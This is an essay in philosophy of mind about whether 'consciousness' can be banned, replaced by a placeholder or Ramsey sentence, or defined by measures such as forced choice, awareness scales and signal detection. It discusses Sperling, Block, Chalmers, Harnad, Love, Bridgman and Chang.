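A long-running dispute about a memory experiment shows how much banning the word "consciousness" can achieve. In *The Information Available in Brief Visual Presentations* (1960), Sperling studied how much people can see in a single glance. People who were shown a card of letters for an instant and asked what they saw insisted that they had seen more than they could remember afterwards. Sperling pointed out that the question "What did you see?" requires them to report both what they remember and what they have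 forgotten.

Five people looked at each card for 50 milliseconds and wrote down whatever they could. On average they got about 4.3 symbols right, whether the card had six symbols or twelve. Showing six-letter cards for as long as half a second made no real difference.

Sperling then borrowed an idea from school examinations, which sample students' knowledge with a few unseen questions. His largest cards had three rows of four symbols, with two letters and two numbers in each row. Immediately after the card disappeared, a high, middle or low tone indicated which row to write down. Because participants could not know the row in advance, their score on it was a fair sample of what they had available from the whole card. They got about three of the four symbols right, so he multiplied by three and estimated that about 9.1 of the twelve symbols had been available. When the tone was delayed by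 a second, they got only 38 per cent right, or between four and five symbols out of twelve, hardly more than when they tried to report the whole card.

For a fraction of a second, then, people have enough information to identify most of the symbols, but they can report only about four before the rest fade. In *Perceptual consciousness overflows cognitive access* (2011), Block thinks that people consciously see the unreported letters too. People say that they saw all or almost all of the letters, and their scores show that they had the information to identify most of them (about 10.5 out of twelve by Block's estimate, rather more than Sperling's own figure). Yet only three or four letters reach what he calls cognitive access, where people can think about and report them. He concludes that we are conscious of more than we can access, and calls this "overflow". He does not claim that any particular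 letter is inaccessible, only that people cannot access all of them.

Michael Cohen and Daniel Dennett disagree. In a passage that Block quotes, they say the letters' identities are "stored unconsciously until the cue brings them to the focus of attention". On this view, people hearing no tone yet are conscious of only a general impression, such as a grid of letters, and mistake it for a detailed one. When they hear the tone, they attend to one row and become conscious of its letters.

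Block finds it hard to understand what it would be like to see letters that are no letters in particular. He also doubts that unconscious memory is good enough to explain the scores. In one test, people who said they had seen nothing had to compare the tilt of a hidden grid with that of a visible one a few seconds later. They were right only slightly more than 55 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. By contrast, researchers in Amsterdam showed people eight rectangles and indicated afterwards which one to remember. People retained about seven of the eight orientations after one second and five after four seconds, more than the four or so that ordinary short-term memory holds. The comparison is not quite fair, because the experimenters had deliberately made the hidden grid hard to see, and information from a clear picture might last longer even if it were unconscious.

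If both sides give up "conscious", "experience" and "aware", they must also give up "see", which can mean either taking in information or having a visual experience. They can still agree that the brain briefly holds enough information to identify most of the letters, that people can report any one row if the tone comes in time but cannot report all three, and that people say "I saw them all".

Some of the dispute survives without the banned words. The two sides still disagree about why people say "I saw them all", which researchers can investigate. Block thinks the remark reflects detailed information about individual letters, whereas Cohen and Dennett think a rough summary would be enough to produce it. Sid Kouider and colleagues put an occasional flipped or rotated letter into rows that they did not ask about, and found that people sometimes reported the normal letter instead. They concluded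 that people have only fragments of the letters in those rows and fill in the rest. Block replies that such errors occurred only 10 to 15 per cent of the time. The experimenters had also dimmed the letters and covered them with a pattern, so people recalled only about 1.5 of the four letters even in the row they had to report. The two sides can also disagree about how long the detailed information lasts, which parts of the brain hold it, and whether attention changes it.

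"Access" is worth banning too, because it has several senses. If a letter is accessible whenever a person could report it on hearing the right tone, then nearly all the letters are accessible and nothing overflows. If, as Block intends, a person has access only to the letters that have actually reached short-term memory, then most letters are unaccessed. *Sid Kouider on Partial Awareness*, a post on a philosophy blog, suggests another sense, in which people who say they saw all the letters must have at least partial access to their own impression of them. Believing them then counts against overflow. *Cognitive Access* (2011), on the same blog, adds that if there is something it is like *for the subject* to see the letters, the subject must have some kind of access to the experience. Block has suggested that this need not be the kind of access that thinking requires. *Does Perceptual Consciousness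 Overflow Cognitive Access?* argues that the memory experiments do not support Block, and rejects the common picture of visual memory as a series of stores that each hold less than the last.

Suppose experiments settled every question that the two sides could state without the banned words. They might show that the brain holds detailed information about nearly every letter for half a second, that this information helps to produce the remark "I saw them all", and that most of it never reaches the memory from which people make reports. Block could still say that people had experienced the letters, and an opponent could still deny it, but neither could state their disagreement without the banned words.

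### Basic concepts

Chalmers describes the same situation with mice. Two people agree about a mouse's brain and behaviour, but one says that mice are conscious and the other denies it. If they ban "conscious", they can still say "phenomenally conscious", "has experiences" or "there is something it is like to be a mouse", but each of these is more or less the same claim. Once they ban all such phrases, they can no longer state a disagreement.

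If two people arguing about whether Pluto is a planet had nothing left to disagree about once they banned the word "planet", that would be a sign that their dispute was verbal. Chalmers points out that moral disputes end in the same way. Two people may agree about all the consequences of a lie, and about every other fact that involves no moral terms, but disagree about whether it was right. If they ban "right", "ought" and other moral terms, they have nothing left to say, but few people would conclude that they only disagreed about vocabulary. Chalmers calls these "bedrock" disputes, meaning genuine disputes about a concept so basic that nobody can restate them in more basic terms. He thinks disputes about phenomenal consciousness are of this kind.

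Anthis imagined a similar case, in which people understand every detail of an AI system but don't know whether it is conscious, and concluded that there was no fact to disagree about. The method of elimination cannot show whether he or Chalmers is right. Chalmers recognises this, and says that when banning a word leaves nothing to discuss, people must find another way to tell whether the dispute was verbal or bedrock.

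Chalmers thinks we should rarely claim to have reached a bedrock concept, one that can't be defined in more basic terms. If two people agree about a vehicle's wheels, engine and uses but disagree about whether it is a car, we would take their dispute to be about the word. One sign that a concept is basic is that it resists analysis but often appears in the analysis of other concepts. Another is that people can conceive of cases that differ only in that respect, as many philosophers say they can conceive of a zombie, a being physically identical to us but without consciousness. Chalmers admits that these signs are fallible. Philosophers also tend to judge whether a concept is basic by the theories they already hold. Dualists are likely to treat "conscious" as basic, and so are some physicalists. A concept can be basic even if the thing it refers to is made of something else, so a physicalist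 can say that experiences are brain states and still deny that talk about them translates into talk about the brain. Dennett, by contrast, holds that once we know what a creature can discriminate, report and think about itself, no real question about its consciousness remains.

Chalmers states the disagreement more exactly with a notion he calls translucency. A sentence is translucent with respect to a set of other sentences if competent speakers who really agree about all the others can disagree about it only verbally. "That is a car" is translucent with respect to sentences about wheels, engines and uses. Dennett's view implies that "mice are conscious" is translucent with respect to everything that biologists could ever say about mice, and Chalmers's view implies that it isn't.

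If consciousness is a basic concept, it is harder to find out whether people share it. We usually suspect that intelligent, well-informed people mean something else when they say things that sound absurd to us. Chalmers imagines one community that says only humans are conscious and another that says flies are. If the concept is basic, he says, both communities may share it and one may just be mistaken, even though we might guess that one is talking about reflecting on oneself and the other about responding to one's surroundings. The experts surveyed in 2025, who were almost evenly split over flies, may likewise share a concept, or they may just as well have different ones. Chalmers's account leaves no easy way to check, since neither definitions nor judgments about cases would settle it.

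### Does a ban force people to invent theories?

Critch's critics said he had forced people to guess at a mechanism by refusing answers such as "experience". One of them compared this to asking people how a refrigerator works. Most people can describe a refrigerator without using the word, for instance as a cold cupboard for food. Far fewer can explain its moving parts, and their explanations would differ even though they would all be talking about refrigerators.

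Yudkowsky's version of the ban also pushes people towards mechanisms, because it asks for observable behaviour and inner workings. He suggested that if "auditory experience" came into dispute, one could replace it with a kind of processing in the human brain that takes sound frequencies as its input. This works for settling an argument about whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it. As an account of what hearing feels like, though, it assumes that the feeling is just the processing, which is what people disagree about. Chalmers's version does not require mechanisms, and allows that there may be no suitable words to replace the banned one.

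An exchange on an internet forum shows how an attempt to replace the word can fail. The person who proposed the ban said that "banana" could easily be replaced with "bent yellow fruit", and asked for a similar phrase for consciousness. The other had already complained that any phrase with the right meaning would be rejected as a synonym, and that any other phrase would be about something else, but eventually suggested "personal perception". The first objected that a robot vacuum cleaner can perceive walls, and that its perceptions are its own. The other replied that the machine does not perceive anything, because perceiving includes being conscious, which reintroduced the banned word.

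That is a real difficulty for definitions, but people can use examples instead, and Schwitzgebel's contain none of the banned words. Someone can mention a stubbed toe and the sound of a fan, contrast them with the growth of fingernails, and ask whether what happens in a mouse when somebody pinches its tail belongs with the toe or with the fingernails. That states the dispute but does not explain it in simpler terms, so Chalmers can still say that the concept is basic.

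The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad accepts that one word has to stay, and proposes "feeling". In *On Weasel-Words Like "Conscious"* (2023), he says that "mind", "mental", "conscious", "aware", "subjective", "experience" and "qualia" are all substitutes for it that only seem to add something. To show this, he replaces each of them with "feeling" or "felt". Somebody had asked him whether some mental states are conscious and others are not. After the replacement, the question is whether some felt states are felt and others are not, which is a contradiction.

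Replacing the word is a good way to expose circular explanations. In *Feeling, Causing and Explaining*, Harnad examines a chatbot's claim that AI learns by computation "rather than conscious experience", and that sentience is therefore not strictly necessary for learning. He asks whether "conscious experience" is just another name for sentience. If it is, the chatbot has only said that AI learns without feeling, so learning does not require feeling. The conclusion follows, but it depends on the premise that AI does not feel, which the chatbot assumed.

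Harnad's treatment of mental states is less successful. He finds a contradiction in "unconscious mental states" only because he replaces both "mental" and "conscious" with "felt". Psychologists who use the phrase usually mean states that carry information and influence thought or behaviour, such as the analysis of grammar during reading. Harnad may think that nobody should call such states mental, but the replacement does not show that psychologists are wrong to do so. He also needs a second word, "sentient", for beings that are capable of feeling, because a person in pain may be slowing down for a yellow traffic light without feeling that they are doing so, and somebody who can feel may not be feeling anything at the moment. Others similarly distinguish creature consciousness from state consciousness.

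"Feeling" has the advantage of being an everyday word, but it suggests some experiences more than others. People feel pain and cold, but they see red and hear music. The participants who thought a simple robot saw red but felt no pain may well have been following this habit of speech. Someone who reads "consciousness" as "feeling" could easily forget that vision is part of what researchers want to explain.

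### Putting X in its place

Banning the word "consciousness" makes people rephrase a claim, whereas replacing it with a placeholder, X, leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged. One can then ask what evidence would bear on the claim and what would follow if it were true.

Block claims that the letters Sperling's participants did not report had X. The scores alone are not evidence for this, because they show only that participants had the information. Block's other evidence is that participants say they saw the letters, which supports his claim only if people can generally tell what has X. This assumption is easier to notice without the word "consciousness". His opponents need a version of it too, since they trust participants who say they had an impression of a grid of letters, and doubt only that the impression was detailed. If the unreported letters had X, then X does not depend on the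 memory people use for reporting, and any theory on which it does is wrong. The claim does not imply anything about whether having X is good or bad for anyone.

Replacing the word has a more striking effect on a moral claim. Nearly everyone accepts that conscious beings deserve moral concern, but nobody has a reason to accept that "beings with X deserve moral concern." People must therefore have been relying on something they took "conscious" to mean, and we can test the claim with each possible meaning in place of X.

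Whether the claim that conscious beings deserve moral concern is convincing depends on what "conscious" means. If it means able to suffer, the claim is convincing, because suffering is bad for whoever undergoes it. If it means awake, the claim does not cover a patient under anaesthetic, whom the surgeon must still treat with care. If it means able to examine one's own thoughts, the claim probably leaves out newborn babies. If it means having a sense of which way is up, one of the answers Critch heard, it is hard to see why that should matter morally at all. If it means sharing information throughout a system, somebody would have to explain why that deserves concern.

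The word "consciousness" refers loosely to several conditions, at least one of which, the capacity to suffer, supports the conclusion that something deserves moral concern. The word also conveys the same sense of importance whichever condition the speaker has in mind. Chalmers says something similar about "torture" and "terrorism", which affect people's attitudes to an act whatever the details. This makes a bad argument easy to miss. Someone could show that a computer program shares information widely, call that consciousness, and conclude that the program deserves moral concern, even though the conclusion is plausible only if the premise is about something like suffering.

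Replacing a word with X can make even a meaningful claim unconvincing, because it removes the word's meaning along with its associations. "People with X should not drive" is unconvincing, but it is true if X is a condition that causes sudden blackouts. The test is whether the speaker can say what X stands for, in words the listener understands, and still reach the conclusion.

When a conversation turns into a debate about consciousness, Critch asks people to talk instead about either "intrinsically valued cognition" or "formidable intelligence". He thinks people value consciousness either for its own sake or because they see it as part of intelligence, and the phrases separate these reasons. "Formidable intelligence" is useful to someone who worries that machines may outwit us, since it applies whether or not machines feel anything. "Intrinsically valued cognition" works less well. Saying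 that beings with such cognition deserve moral concern is close to saying that we should care about what we value, and it doesn't specify whose values count. Neither phrase mentions feeling, so neither expresses the view that we should protect pigs because pain hurts them.

### Ramsey sentences

A placeholder contains no information by itself, but the theory it appears in can supply some. In the 1920s the British philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey showed how to state a scientific theory without its technical terms, and around 1970 the American philosopher David Lewis turned this into a way of defining those terms. Lewis compared the method to a detective's account of a murder. The detective tells the household that X, Y and Z plotted it, then describes what each of them did. The listeners don't know who X is, but if exactly one person fits the description, that person is X.

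Here is a toy theory of consciousness with three clauses:

1. When people attend to a picture, they usually become conscious of it.
2. Being conscious of a picture enables people to describe it.
3. A general anaesthetic prevents people from being conscious of a picture.

Let c stand for being conscious of a picture, and T(c) for all three clauses together. To get the Ramsey sentence, we replace c with a variable, x, and say that something fits:

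*There is exactly one x such that attending to a picture usually brings about x, x enables people to describe the picture, and a general anaesthetic prevents x.*

In logical notation this is ∃!x T(x), where ∃! means "there is exactly one". Lewis could then define consciousness of a picture as the x that makes T(x) true. The new sentence omits the word "consciousness" but keeps all the theory's predictions, because any consequence of the three clauses that did not contain the word still follows.

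Researchers could then look for whatever fits all three clauses. If only one thing fits, such as a process that broadcasts information about the picture to many parts of the brain, then being conscious of the picture is that process. If nothing fits, even roughly, they could conclude that the theory was wrong and perhaps that its term referred to nothing, as happened with phlogiston. If several things fit, the sentence is false, because it says that exactly one thing does. For instance, storing the picture in short-term memory could satisfy the clauses just as broadcasting does, and researchers would then need another clause to separate the two. Papineau's doppelganger is a harder example of the same problem, because no clause that researchers could check in humans would separate the physical process from the pattern of organisation.

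Writing a Ramsey sentence requires people to state how much they believe about consciousness, and shows which terms the theory doesn't need. But the toy theory leaves out how it feels to see the picture. Anyone who can conceive of a zombie will say that x could occur in a being with no experience. We could add a fourth clause, "it feels like something to have x", but this only helps readers who already understand "feels like something", so we run into Sutherland's circle again. If we replace that phrase with another variable, y, the clause means only that x comes with y.

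Lewis did not consider this a defect, since he thought our everyday beliefs about mental states define those states by their causes and effects. Chalmers accepts the method in physics. He thinks that once people agree on a Ramsey sentence describing a particle and its properties, any remaining dispute about the particle's spin is verbal, but he doesn't think the same is true of consciousness. They disagree about whether a complete description of what consciousness does would leave anything out, and writing the theory as a Ramsey sentence does not settle that.

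### The Meaning of Life test

One can also replace the word with a phrase that has associations of its own, rather than removing the word's associations. In *Consciousness, AI, and the Limits of Scientific Explanation*, Love (2026) proposes replacing "consciousness" with "the Meaning of Life". He says that if the new claim is obviously absurd, perhaps the old one was too. He tries this on a 2008 paper by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, whose integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a measurable quantity called Φ (phi). The paper's title changes from "Consciousness as Integrated Information" to "The Meaning of Life as Integrated Information", which Love thinks sounds like a tedious self-help book.

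This does not work as a test, because almost any scientific claim would fail it. Temperature reflects the motion of molecules, but it makes no sense to say that the meaning of life does. Love's test would also rule out research he considers good science, such as the study of how experience breaks down under anaesthesia. "The Meaning of Life breaks down under anaesthesia" is as silly as the new version of Tononi's title. The comparison is fair only if consciousness resembles the meaning of life in the relevant way, and Love needs a separate argument for that.

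Love argues that science is third-personal. Its findings do not depend on who makes them, and any observer, even an alien, could in principle reproduce them. Phenomenal consciousness is first-personal, because it consists in how things appear to the subject. No method leads from third-person descriptions to first-person facts, and Love thinks none is possible even in principle. He concludes that explaining why brain activity comes with experience is not a scientific problem, and that science can't determine whether an animal or a machine is conscious. It can still study the brain activity that accompanies experience, just as a survey can show what people believe about the meaning of life without showing what that meaning is.

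Love supports this with cases in which third-person evidence seems insufficient, such as Nagel's bat. Doctors have no biological marker that can prove or disprove a patient's pain, and still rely on what the patient says. Under Tononi's theory, a suitably connected power grid could have a higher Φ than a human brain, but nobody could check whether it was conscious because it cannot report anything. Other researchers assess AI systems with lists of indicators taken from several theories. Love calls this a surrender, an admission that nobody knows which measure is right.

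The weak point is the word "first-personal", which can mean two things. A toothache is first-personal in that it exists only for the person who has it, but that doesn't mean only that person can have good evidence about it, a distinction John Searle has long insisted on. A dentist can find the rotten tooth, give an injection, and learn from the patient's relief that the tooth was the cause. Love also says that science describes a world that would exist without any observers. If science could study only what would exist without observers, it could not study memories or opinions, which would disappear along with the people who have them. But Love counts opinion surveys as good science. The requirement to be third-personal must therefore apply to science's methods, and those methods can study a person's experience.

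Love could rightly reply that the dentist still has to trust the patient's report, and this makes his argument much stronger for power grids than for people. With people, researchers can compare reports with behaviour and brain activity, and look for an account that explains why these usually, but not always, agree. It is uncertain whether they could extend such an account to beings that cannot report, but Love claims that no theory could ever do it. To rule out all future theories, he has to assume that a third-person account of experience would always leave out what matters. This is very close to the inscrutable concept of consciousness that Rosenthal and Weisberg described. Their objection applies here too, because Love has built his conclusion into his idea of consciousness instead of arguing for it.

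Love extends the argument to deliberation and understanding, which he thinks also depend on how they feel to the person. He also applies it to AI. In May 2026 the biologist Richard Dawkins spent a couple of days talking to the AI system Claude and declared that it was conscious, and critics ridiculed him. Love says that Dawkins and his critics both made the mistake of treating a question that science cannot answer as though evidence could settle it.

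When critics asked whether his view stops us from saying even that a calculator is not conscious, Love answered that we can say so with confidence, using analogy, behavioural evidence, philosophical argument and what a culture has learned over time. He thinks we can reject in the same way the claim that the highest point of human life is eating a particular snack while standing on one leg. He considers it reasonable to give more moral consideration to systems whose behaviour is richer and more flexible. He also expects opinions about machines to change as they did about octopuses, which several countries have recently begun to protect.

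This is sensible advice, but it is hard to reconcile with Love's main claim. A calculator's behaviour and workings are third-person facts. If they justify our confidence that it feels nothing, third-person evidence does bear on whether something is conscious, even if it falls short of proof. Love partly recognises this difficulty. He admits that with the calculator we know the answer we want and work backwards to the reasons, so the case shows little about whether the analogy with ourselves is reliable. He gives no other reason to rule out that a better understanding of human experience would make such analogies more reliable.

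## Can consciousness be defined by how it is measured?

A researcher can keep the word "consciousness" and define it by a test. For example, people might count as conscious of a picture if they say they saw it, or if they can answer questions about it correctly. Such a definition avoids Sutherland's circle, but researchers have several tests, and a person looking at one picture can pass some and fail others.

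### Bridgman's proposal

The idea of defining a concept by how it is measured comes from Percy Bridgman, an American physicist who produced pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone had before. Existing gauges broke down at such pressures, so he had to devise new ones and ask what "pressure" meant where nobody could measure it. He also learned from Einstein that "at the same time" has no definite meaning for two distant events until somebody specifies how to compare their times. Bridgman (1927) concluded that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations", meaning the steps used to measure it. Philosophers call this view operationalism.

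Bridgman's main example was length, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) explains. People measure a room with a ruler, but they find the distance to the moon by timing a light signal there and back. He held that these are strictly two concepts and should have two names. He accepted a single name only as a convenience, and only if the two methods gave the same number wherever both could be used.

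In 1966 the philosopher Carl Hempel objected that concepts would then multiply without end. Mercury, alcohol and electrical thermometers would each define a different concept of temperature, and nobody could state a single law about temperature. Scientists also use their theories to correct their tests. Michigan Tech's *Operationism*, a set of lecture notes on Hempel's argument, gives the example of defining an acid as anything that turns blue litmus paper red. Chemists with a theory of acids can explain why litmus usually works and recognise an acid too weak to affect it. A strict operationalist cannot say that a test has gone wrong, because if "temperature" meant the reading on a particular thermometer, that reading would be right even if the thermometer were cracked.

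Bridgman later admitted that his remark about concepts and operations, taken out of context, was "obviously going too far", but by then psychologists had adopted it. S. S. Stevens, who studied hearing at Harvard, wrote that "to experience is, for the purpose of science, to react discriminately". By that definition, a robot that sorts boxes by colour experiences colour, and a blindsight patient who points to a light experiences it even while denying that he sees it. Bridgman disliked this use of his idea. He thought operations were "as private as my toothache", because each scientist has to judge for himself whether he has carried them out properly, and he told a correspondent that he had "rather washed [his] hands" of Stevens.

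Other psychologists used operational definitions more modestly. Edward Tolman, who worked with rats, defined hunger as the time since the last feeding. He did not deny that hunger is also a feeling, but he needed something he could control. The philosopher Uljana Feest describes such definitions as partial and temporary, because they specify which evidence a scientist will accept for now. Psychologists still use operational definitions this way, and Hempel's objection does not apply to this use. In *A Deeper Look at the "Neural Correlate of Consciousness"*, Fink (2016) argues that scientists can define a newly invented term however they like, but a definition of an existing term should preserve what people meant by it. "Consciousness" has been in use for centuries, so people can ask whether a test for it is a good one.

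### Five measures for a brief image

In *Calibration in Consciousness Science*, the philosopher Matthias Michel describes a typical experiment. A shape flashes on a screen, and a second image, called a mask, follows so quickly that the shape is hard to see. The participant presses a button to say whether the shape was a square or a diamond, then answers "Seen or guessed?" This is repeated about two thousand times. Researchers have five main ways of deciding from such answers whether the participant was conscious of the shape.

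| Measure | What the participant does | What counts as being conscious of the shape |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Picks "square" or "diamond", guessing if necessary | Being right more often than guessing would allow |
| Free report | Says whether they saw it | Saying that they did |
| Confidence rating | Says how sure they are of their choice | Being surer when right than when wrong |
| Wagering | Bets money on their choice | Betting more when right than when wrong |
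| Perceptual Awareness Scale | Rates how clear the experience was, in four steps from "no experience" to "absolutely clear" | Giving any rating above "no experience" |

Forced choice is an objective measure and the others are subjective, although the psychologists who introduced wagering called it objective. They thought that people have a reason to bet on whatever they know and find betting more natural than describing an experience. Their critics reply that people bet according to how confident they feel, so a wager is a kind of confidence rating.

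Thomas Ramsøy and Morten Overgaard developed the Perceptual Awareness Scale in 2004 by asking people to invent their own categories for how clearly they saw simple coloured shapes. Almost everyone settled on four, including "a brief glimpse" for when they sensed something but could not make out its shape or colour. If researchers count a glimpse as awareness, they may wrongly conclude that someone who saw only a flicker was conscious of whether it was a square or a diamond.

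People have known for well over a century that these measures can conflict. *Consciousness Under the Spotlight* (Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Charles Peirce and Joseph Jastrow compared slightly different pressures on a finger, using themselves as participants. They rated how strongly one seemed heavier than the other, from 0 to 3. Even when they gave a 0, meaning they noticed no difference, they picked the heavier one more than half the time. They were therefore aware of the difference if awareness is measured by choices, but not if it is measured by ratings.

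In 1960 the psychologist Charles Eriksen argued that people's ratings of their own awareness might show only how much evidence they want before saying yes. Many researchers then gave up on reports and treated people as unaware only if their forced choices were no better than chance. Reports came back into favour in the 1990s, when Crick and Koch's programme led neuroscientists to look for brain activity that accompanies experience.

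Researchers who use both kinds of measure can find two thresholds for an image. Below the subjective threshold, people say they see nothing, and below the objective threshold, they cannot tell a square from a diamond. The objective threshold is usually lower, so people can identify some images fairly well while denying that they see them. People count as conscious of these images if consciousness is defined by forced choice, but not if it is defined by report. A few experiments have found no gap between the thresholds, and some have found that the subjective threshold was lower, so the gap may depend partly on the task.

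The choice of measure affects what scientists conclude about the unconscious mind. In one brain-scanning study that Jimenez and colleagues review, successive visual areas carried increasing information about the category of an image (such as face or house) even when people said they had not seen it, much as they do for visible images. There was no such increase for images that people could not discriminate. Scientists who rely on reports will therefore conclude that the brain does much more unconscious sorting than those who rely on forced choice.

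### Equal sensitivity, different reports

Signal detection theory explains how objective and subjective measures can disagree about the same people. Suppose Anna and Ben each watch a screen on which a faint image sometimes appears, and say after each trial whether they saw it. Anna says "seen" on 69 per cent of the trials with an image (her hit rate) and 31 per cent of those without one (her false-alarm rate). Ben's hit rate is 31 per cent and his false-alarm rate is 7 per cent.

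The theory measures sensitivity by a quantity called d′ (pronounced "d prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. Half the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.50) is 0. From a standard table, z(0.69) is about 0.50, z(0.31) is about −0.50, and z(0.07) is about −1.48. This gives:

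- Anna: d′ = 0.50 − (−0.50) = 1.00
- Ben: d′ = −0.50 − (−1.48) = 0.98

Their sensitivity is practically the same, yet when the image is there Anna says "seen" more than twice as often as Ben.

The theory assumes that every trial produces some signal in the visual system, even when the screen is blank, because the system is noisy. An image adds to the signal, by about one standard deviation on average for both Anna and Ben, and d′ measures that difference. But each of them must also set a criterion, which is how strong a signal has to be before they call it "seen". Anna says "seen" whenever the signal is at least half a standard deviation above the average for a blank screen, while Ben says it only when the signal is at least one and a half above. Ben's higher criterion gives him fewer false alarms than Anna but also fewer hits. If the experimenter showed them two screens in each trial, one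 blank and one with an image, and made them choose the one with the image, the criterion would not matter. The theory predicts that both would be right about 76 per cent of the time.

Anna and Ben have the same d′ because it leaves out the criterion, but their free reports differ because those depend on it. It is harder to say what the criterion represents. Perhaps Anna and Ben have the same faint experiences, and Ben is more reluctant to call them "seeing". Or perhaps a signal has to be stronger in Ben's brain before he experiences anything. Either explanation fits the same percentages. Anna's false alarms are just as hard to interpret, since she may have been guessing or may really have seemed to see something on a blank screen.

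Experimenters can partly separate what people experience from how they decide to answer by shifting the criterion for answering on purpose. The experiments in *Confidence reports during perceptual decision making dissociate from changes in subjective experience* varied the payoffs for people's answers and the base rate, meaning how often each kind of stimulus came up. People also reproduced what they had seen, to check whether the stimulus looked any different. Neither change affected the reproductions, which is good evidence that money and expectations can change what people say without changing how things look to them. But reproductions can be biased too, and the paper warns that no one can be certain that any measure captures experience alone.

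Other experimenters try to remove the criterion from reports. In the version that Jimenez and colleagues describe, people see something in each of two intervals, but only one interval contains the relevant feature, such as a tilt. If people can tell the direction of the tilt but say that both intervals were equally visible, the experimenters conclude that they perceived the tilt unconsciously. Neither Anna's generosity nor Ben's caution would affect this comparison, but it still depends on people correctly comparing two of their own experiences.

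### Which scale is best?

In a 2010 study summarised by Jimenez and colleagues, Kristian Sandberg and colleagues had people identify masked images and compared three subjective measures: the Perceptual Awareness Scale, confidence ratings and wagers. Each measure had four steps (the wagers were 5, 10, 15 or 20 euros), so only the instructions differed. Ratings on the Perceptual Awareness Scale were the most closely related to accuracy, followed by confidence ratings and then wagers. The researchers also judged the Perceptual Awareness Scale the most exhaustive, meaning it picked up the faintest traces of awareness. They thought that people had followed their instructions. People who have to bet will report how they want to bet, which is related to what they saw but not the same.

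Later comparisons have complicated the ranking. Michał Wierzchoń and colleagues found that the Perceptual Awareness Scale was the most exhaustive only when people rated their experience after identifying the image. When the rating came first, confidence ratings did better. The order should not matter if clarity ratings directly reflect experience, so people may be partly judging how well they have just answered. Another group found that confidence ratings predicted accuracy better than visibility ratings did.

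The scales are supposed to help show whether people can perceive things unconsciously, but all these studies judge a scale by how well it follows accuracy, which favours one answer to that question. If people can identify images unconsciously, even a perfect scale would have some correct answers at its lowest step, from people who experienced nothing but guessed well. Ranking scales higher for having fewer correct answers at that step would then penalise those that record unconscious perception correctly. Sandberg's ranking should therefore persuade only someone who already believes that accurate answers usually come from conscious seeing.

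In *The Mismeasure of Consciousness*, Michel raises a different problem with the Perceptual Awareness Scale. He thinks it may measure how intense and precise the content of an experience is, instead of how conscious the person is of it. Researchers often assume that someone who reports an "almost clear" image is more conscious of it than someone who reports a "brief glimpse", but people can be fully conscious of something blurred, like the shape in the twilight mist. Sharper content would also make the image easier to identify, which would explain why people who give higher ratings identify images more accurately, whether or not consciousness comes in degrees.

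One candidate for the brain activity that underlies visual consciousness is a wave that peaks over the back of the head about 200 milliseconds after an image appears. Another is a later wave, at about 300 milliseconds, recorded further forward. Studies using the Perceptual Awareness Scale mostly support the earlier wave. In one, earlier activity at the back of the brain predicted people's ratings, and later frontal activity did not. But if the scale measures clarity, the earlier wave may reflect the process that makes an image clear, and the later one could still be what makes it conscious.

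In *No validity without a theory*, Skóra, Del Pin and colleagues reply that Michel's objection holds only under certain theoretical assumptions. For example, someone who thinks that being more conscious of a thing is the same as having a clearer experience of it will see no gap between what the scale measures and what it is meant to measure. This reply may be right, but it makes it even harder to define consciousness by a scale, because people with different theories will disagree about what the scale measures.

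### The circle

To check whether a measure of consciousness is accurate, researchers need to know in some cases whether the person really was conscious of the image, and they can only find that out with a measure. The philosopher Alvin Goldman argued that if scientists found something in the brain that always goes with people's reports of experience, it would confirm the reports only if it were itself an accurate sign of consciousness. He asked how anyone could establish that without relying on reports. Liz Irvine argues that without another method to compare with introspection, scientists cannot say when a person has reported an experience wrongly. On her view, even an extreme criterion, much higher than Ben's, would not count as a mistake.

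Ned Block described a similar circle in 2007, which he called a methodological puzzle. Suppose we want to know whether people have experiences they cannot report. We could start with clear cases, in which people are confident of what they see and nobody has reason to doubt them, find out what happens in their brains, and then look for the same activity in people who report nothing. But in the clear cases the brain both produces the experience and makes it available for report, so we have to decide whether the activity that makes it reportable is part of what makes it conscious. If it is, there are no unreportable experiences, and if it is not, there may be some. We therefore need to answer the original question before we can use this method to investigate it.

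In a later essay, Block calls this the measurement problem and traces it to the difference between experience and cognition. He proposes to solve it by choosing the view that makes the best sense of psychology and neuroscience together, which he thinks is overflow.

Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues were more cautious in a 2006 paper. They called images that are too weak to become conscious "subliminal", and images that are strong enough but do not receive attention "preconscious". For example, a driver who is thinking about work may not notice a road sign that they would have seen clearly if they had paid attention. Someone could say that the driver experienced the sign without being able to report it. Dehaene and colleagues held that experiments could not yet test this, so they counted preconscious images as not conscious.

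The word "yet" separates their view from strict operationalism. If consciousness is defined as what people can report, "unreportable experience" is a contradiction, like "unmarried husband". Dehaene and colleagues instead left open whether such experience exists, as a question that a better method might answer. Cohen and Dennett take a firmer position in *Consciousness cannot be separated from function*. They imagine a patient whose brain has a working colour area that surgeons have cut off from the rest of the brain. The patient looks at an apple and says that he can see no colour. They argue that a theory on which he is still experiencing red could never be shown wrong, because nothing he says or does could count against it.

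Their example is persuasive about the isolated patch of brain, where there is no one to ask, but less so about Sperling's letters, where there is a person to ask and the dispute is over how to interpret the answers.

Gamez (2014), in *The measurement of consciousness*, suggests that researchers state their position as an assumption. During an experiment on the brain activity that goes with consciousness, they assume that people could report all their conscious states, even if nobody asks about every one. Otherwise, the "unconscious" trials might be full of unreported experiences, and comparing them with the conscious trials would be pointless. The results then depend on this assumption. Gamez restricts it to experiments, and thinks it possible or even likely that people have inaccessible experiences at other times. This approach is honest, and most laboratories could accept it without changing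 anything they do. But they would not be testing Block's claim, since they would have assumed it to be false.

### How thermometers escaped a similar circle

Early researchers on heat faced much the same problem. To check that mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter, they needed to measure its temperature with a thermometer they could trust. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, described how they solved this problem in his 2004 book *Inventing Temperature*, and Michel and others have borrowed his account.

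The people who first measured temperature started from touch. The first instruments, called thermoscopes, showed whether something was getting hotter or colder but had no numbers. People had some trust in them because they agreed with touch in ordinary cases, such as boiling water and snow. Everyone knew that touch could be wrong, but nobody had reason to think it was always wrong.

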